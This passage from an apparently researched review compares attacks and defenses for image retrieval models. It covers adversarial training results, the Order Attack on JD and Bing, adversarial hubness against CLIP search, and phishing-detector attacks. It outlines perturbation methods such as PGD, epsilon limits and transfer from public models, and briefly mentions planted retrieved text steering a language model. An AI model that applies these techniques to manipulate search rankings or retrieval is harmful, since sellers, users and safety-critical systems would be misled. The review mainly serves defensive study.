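The full method beats Anti-Collapse Triplet on both measures in all three datasets. On Cars, its R@1 is less than one point below the undefended network's, but that small gap may not reflect the defense alone, because the two networks trained on different triplets. The undefended network used random triplets, while the 2022 method used Softhard, which favours matching images far from the anchor and non-matching images close to it.

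Zhou and Patel say that their high R@1 "largely stems from" this choice. Their other results support this. On Cars, the full method scores 35.5 on mean average precision, a measure of the whole ranking, while the undefended network scores 23.8. On CUB, switching an undefended network from random triplets to Softhard raised mean average precision from 26.1 to 35.8. The paper gives no undefended Softhard result for Cars, so it is unknown how much the defense itself lowers R@1 there. On CUB, the undefended Softhard network had an R@1 of 55.7%, about 18 points higher than the defended network.

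The undefended networks may also have been weaker than necessary because of how long they were trained. Zhou and colleagues note in the 2021 preprint that they trained all versions of a network for the same number of rounds, which caused the undefended ones to overfit. The loss of accuracy would look larger if the undefended networks had been trained better.

The 2022 method can be compared more fairly with Anti-Collapse Triplet when both use the same sampling strategy. The table below makes this comparison on CUB, again listing R@1 followed by ERS. Training compute is measured as the number of gradient computations per update, which is the number of PGD steps plus one.

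| PGD steps | Training cost | Anti-Collapse, random | Anti-Collapse, Softhard | Full 2022 method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 46.5 / 5.8 | 53.0 / 5.1 | 45.2 / 15.2 |
| 4 | 5 | 38.4 / 13.9 | 49.3 / 7.1 | 41.8 / 24.6 |
| 8 | 9 | 30.6 / 31.3 | 42.8 / 18.7 | 37.2 / 33.5 |
| 16 | 17 | 28.6 / 34.7 | 40.5 / 23.7 | 35.5 / 36.0 |
| 32 | 33 | 27.5 / 33.9 | 39.4 / 24.2 | 34.9 / 36.0 |

At eight steps, Anti-Collapse Triplet with Softhard is more accurate than the 2022 method but much less robust. But with four steps, the 2022 method has a higher R@1 and a slightly higher ERS than Anti-Collapse Triplet with Softhard and 32 steps, and it uses less than a sixth of the training computation. So Hardness Manipulation does improve results on CUB, even though sampling explains much of its accuracy.

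The top rows are a less reliable guide to efficiency. Each PGD step in these experiments changes a pixel by 1/255, so two steps can change it by at most 2/255, while the attacks used to compute the ERS change pixels by up to 8/255. In 2021, Anti-Collapse Triplet reached an ERS of 18.9 on CUB with one step, probably because its single step could cover the full 8/255. The 2022 method with two steps is far more accurate than Anti-Collapse Triplet, which had an R@1 of 31.4%, but its ERS is only 15.2.

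More computation eventually stops helping. Going from eight steps to 32 raised the 2022 method's ERS on CUB by 2.5 points but lowered its R@1 by 2.3. On Cars, ERS fell from 47.9 to 46.0. Replacing ResNet-18 with the larger ResNet-50 helped Anti-Collapse Triplet a little, raising its ERS on CUB from 33.9 to 36.2 and its R@1 from 27.5% to 31.7%. Zhou and Patel tested their 2022 method only on ResNet-18 with triplet loss and embeddings scaled to length 1.

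When an attacker altered the query to push the top result out of the first four, an undefended network almost never kept it there. With the full 2022 method and eight training steps, the result stayed in the first four in 44.5% of attacks on product photos, 9.6% on Cars and 2.3% on CUB.

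## What do the results mean for the safety of systems in use?

Zhou's experiments show that attacks can change rankings, but the harms that might follow, such as lost sales or impersonation, are mostly argued rather than tested. Zhou and Patel make the broadest claim, that security, safety and fairness are all at risk. DARPA, the US military's research agency, supported their paper through its GARD program.

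In the four papers' examples, someone deliberately alters an image to make a system fail. The papers do not address another problem that AI researchers call "safety", in which a model pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Their networks only turn images into embeddings, and any harmful goal is the attacker's. The experiments also give little support to the fairness claim, because they rank images of digits, birds, cars and products and do not compare how a system treats different groups of people.

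### Lost sales and impersonation

Zhou and colleagues reason that a product's position affects how often shoppers click on it, and that clicks affect sales. Both claims are plausible, but the researchers measured neither clicks nor sales. A seller probably loses more sales when a product drops off the first page than when it moves from second place to fifth, which is the kind of change the Order Attack makes.

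Zhou and Patel warn about attacks on face identification but did not test them. Their closest evidence is an attack that makes a query resemble a random image. On an undefended network for bird photos, it brought the two to an average cosine similarity of 0.883. A similar attack on faces might well work if the attacker can submit a digital file. At a door with a camera, the perturbation would have to survive being photographed, but Zhou's group tested only altered digital files.

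### Who could alter the image

Sellers can alter their own product photos, but they don't normally control a rival's. To lower a rival's product in the search results, they would have to tamper with the photos that shoppers send or get shoppers to search with a prepared photo. Someone who can tamper with photos in transit could probably change the returned results directly, which would be simpler.

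The Order Attack needs the least access, and it had some success on JD and Bing. JD's daily limit would let one free account prepare five photos a day at 100 queries each. Showing fewer results makes the attack harder. In Zhou's simulations with five product photos at ε = 4/255, the average score fell from 0.287 when the attacker could see 50 results to 0.154 with only five.

The threat is more direct when the attacker naturally supplies the query. *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics* (2025) gives the example of someone who alters an image so that a search for similar images fails to trace its source.

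Phishing detection is another example, because some detectors compare a screenshot of a suspicious page with screenshots of well-known sites, and the attacker decides how the phishing page looks. In *Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep Metric Learning*, Panum, Wang and colleagues (2021) tested attacks on screenshots of 146 brands and their imitators. With changes of at most 0.01 per pixel value, an attack cut the R@1 of an ordinary triplet network from 81.9% to 20.8%. The R@1 of VisualPhishNet, a detector whose developers had tried to make it robust, fell from 64.0% to 42.8%. The group altered the screenshots directly, so a real attacker would still have to build a web page that produces the same pixels.

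### Attacks on search with public models

In Zhou's tests, perturbations rarely worked on a network other than the one used to compute them. This limitation protects a service less if the service uses a publicly released model or a close relative of one. Many newer search systems use such models, often one like CLIP, which places images and text in the same embedding space so that a caption can retrieve a photo.

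In *Adversarial Hubness in Multi-Modal Retrieval*, Zhang, Suya and colleagues (2024) tried to make a single image come first in as many searches as possible. They averaged the embeddings of 100 random captions and used PGD to move an image's embedding towards that average, with a perturbation limit of 16/255. They added the altered image to a collection of 5,000 photos and searched the collection with 25,000 captions. The altered image came first for more than 21,000 captions, while the unaltered photo that came first most often did so for 102.

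Zhou's Candidate Attack tests measured success only on the queries that the attacker had optimized for, whereas Zhang and colleagues tested almost entirely on captions that the attacker had not used. They do not cite Zhou's papers, so their work is independent evidence that an attacker can manipulate a search by moving a candidate's embedding.

Searching with an image instead of a caption made the attack less effective. In a collection of 200 bird photos, the altered image came first in 5.5% of searches, though it reached the top ten in 87.7%. The paper suggests this is because photos lie closer to one another than to any text, so an altered photo has to outrank much closer matches.

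They also attacked models without using those models' parameters, by optimizing the image on three other models at once. The altered image still came first in about 76% of caption searches against two models that share the core of their image encoder, but in 0.2% or less against the other two. An outsider therefore needs a good guess about which model a service uses.

Attackers with access only to public versions of CLIP partly succeeded against an image search application that uses a private variant. The application comes from Pinecone, a company that sells databases for embeddings. Their altered bird photo came first in 7.5% of searches and appeared in the top five in 31.7%. A photo placed at random among 200 would reach the top five about 2.5% of the time.

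One defense lowers the scores of images that come up for too many typical queries. It cut the share of searches in which the altered image came first from 85.1% to zero. It did much less against images altered to target a single topic, which still came first in 95.3% of searches on that topic, compared with 100% without the defense. That is because these images rarely come up for the typical queries that the defense relies on.

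Search systems also supply language models with documents to base their answers on. Zhang and colleagues describe earlier attacks in which planted text is retrieved and then leads the model to a harmful answer. Their own experiments test only retrieval, so they do not show that an altered image would change what a language model writes.

### Can direct adversarial training work?

Panum and colleagues described VisualPhishNet as the only earlier attempt to train a robust metric learning model, although Zhou's 2020 defense had already appeared. Unlike Zhou's group, they got a direct form of min-max training to work. With the contrastive loss, which pulls matching pairs together and pushes other pairs apart, this training raised R@1 under attack on Stanford Online Products from 0.7% to 53.6%, while R@1 on unaltered photos fell from 71.8% to 66.7%. With the triplet loss, R@1 under attack rose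 from 0.2% to 39.3%.

Their training was gentler than the kind that collapsed in Zhou's experiments. They used one gradient step and set ε to 0.01, about a third of Zhou's 8/255. They perturbed only the matching image because this leaves the distance between the anchor and the non-matching image unchanged, and training can become unstable when that distance gets too small. Their test was also easier than the one used to calculate ERS, with only five PGD steps towards one goal.

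Later experiments suggest that perturbing fewer images is not enough to prevent collapse. In *Collapse-Aware Triplet Decoupling for Adversarially Robust Image Retrieval*, Tian, Lin and colleagues (2024) trained networks on bird photos at 8/255 without protection against collapse. Perturbing only the anchor gave an R@1 of 7.8%, and perturbing only the other two images gave 4.4%. Both choices change the distance to the non-matching image. Panum's success could therefore come from the smaller perturbations, the choice of the matching image, or both.

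### Improving on Zhou's defenses

Tian and colleagues argue that Hardness Manipulation loses some robustness because it restricts the perturbations to avoid collapse. Their method, CA-TRIDE, alternates between perturbing the anchor in one training batch and the other two images of each triplet in the next. Perturbing one side at a time moves the embeddings farther. To prevent collapse, the method tracks a version of hardness that gives more weight to images near the anchor and limits the perturbation when this measure reaches zero.

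They also proposed a replacement for ERS, called the Adversarial Resistance Score (ARS). It measures how much of the change that an attacker wanted did not happen:

ARS = 100 × (1 − (result − start) / (goal − start)).

Suppose an attacker wants to raise a candidate's rank from 50% to 0% and gets it to 15.5%. The attack achieves 69% of the intended change, so the network scores 31. The final score averages eight such measurements.

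The table gives R@1 in percent, then ERS, then ARS.

| Training method | PGD steps | CUB (birds) | Cars | Stanford Online Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Collapse Triplet | 32 | 27.5 / 33.9 / 40.3 | 43.4 / 38.6 / 41.4 | 47.5 / 50.8 / 54.9 |
| Full 2022 method | 32 | 34.9 / 36.0 / 47.2 | 60.2 / 46.0 / 52.9 | 46.8 / 61.6 / 77.7 |
| CA-TRIDE | 16 | 34.9 / 38.6 / 51.6 | 60.7 / 47.7 / 57.2 | 48.3 / 62.4 / 81.3 |

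CA-TRIDE has the highest ERS and ARS on all three datasets, and its R@1 is no lower than the 2022 method's. Training on CUB took 470 minutes instead of 550. Its advantage on Cars is doubtful, though, because Zhou and Patel's eight-step version had already reached a slightly higher ERS and R@1.

Tian and colleagues left the cosine similarity test out of ARS, arguing that their networks learn from ordinary distances. That reason is weak for embeddings of length 1, because their squared distance is 2 − 2 × cosine similarity. Their second complaint about ERS, that it doesn't account for how similar the images were before the attack, is more convincing. On CUB, CA-TRIDE places images of different classes only 0.287 apart on average, which corresponds to a similarity of about 0.96. An attack that ends at a similarity of 0.97 has therefore hardly changed anything, yet the network gets only 3 points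 out of 100 under ERS.

A weakness of ARS, as of ERS, is that a collapsed network can still score well because its R@1 is already so low that an attack can hardly reduce it.

Zhou and Patel expect a network that withstands their white-box attacks to be robust in general, since black-box attackers have less information. This is reasonable for attacks with the same goals and limit ε, but it does not cover larger changes or untested goals. In *RetrievalGuard*, Wu, Zhang and Huang (2022) instead prove that a search result is robust. They modify a search model so that its output can change only gradually as the image changes, then calculate how large a change the top result is certain to withstand. Their guarantee applies to a limit on the combined size of all the pixel changes, while Zhou's ε limits each pixel's change separately, so the results are hard to compare.

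### Defending larger models

*Adversarially Robust CLIP Models* is evidence that adversarial training can work well on the large models in modern search systems, though Zhang and colleagues doubt that it will. When an attacker altered the query, the retrieval precision of ordinary CLIP fell close to zero. Versions with adversarial training kept much more of their precision and lost only a little on unaltered images.

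*Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (Kira, Rasheed and Mazzara, 2026) builds directly on Zhou's attacks and studies a use where mistakes could cause physical harm. A robot or self-driving car can estimate its location by searching a database of street photos with its camera image. The researchers attacked two current models, SuperVLAD and BoQ, which normally rank a correct place first in 84% and 88% of searches on average. With changes of at most 1/255, that share fell to 0.2% or less on all four test sets.

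The attacker in this test knows the model's parameters and the embeddings of the database photos, and can edit the digital camera image. Someone with that much access to a vehicle could probably mislead it in cruder ways. The group did not test altered street signs or other physical changes, which would need less access.

Their defense trains the released model further on perturbed queries, with a penalty that keeps each perturbed query's embedding close to the released model's embedding of the unaltered image. They compared it with plain adversarial training, which lacks this penalty. The table gives the average R@1 for SuperVLAD on the four test sets, in percent.

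| Training | No attack | ε = 2/255 | ε = 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 84.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Plain adversarial training | 61.7 | 46.4 | 32.0 |
| With the added penalty | 71.9 | 46.1 | 22.8 |

Plain adversarial training did not collapse here. It perturbed only the query, raised the perturbation limit gradually, and also trained on unaltered images. It still lowered accuracy by more than 22 points. Adding the penalty recovered about ten of those points but weakened protection at 4/255.

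The loss differs widely between test sets, which the averages don't show. Kira and colleagues allowed a loss of at most five points on the images they used to choose the final model. On one test set of city photos, the loss was under two points. On the two sets with strong changes of season or lighting, it was 17 to 21 points for SuperVLAD and up to 24 for BoQ. They advise developers to measure the loss on images from the place where the system will run.
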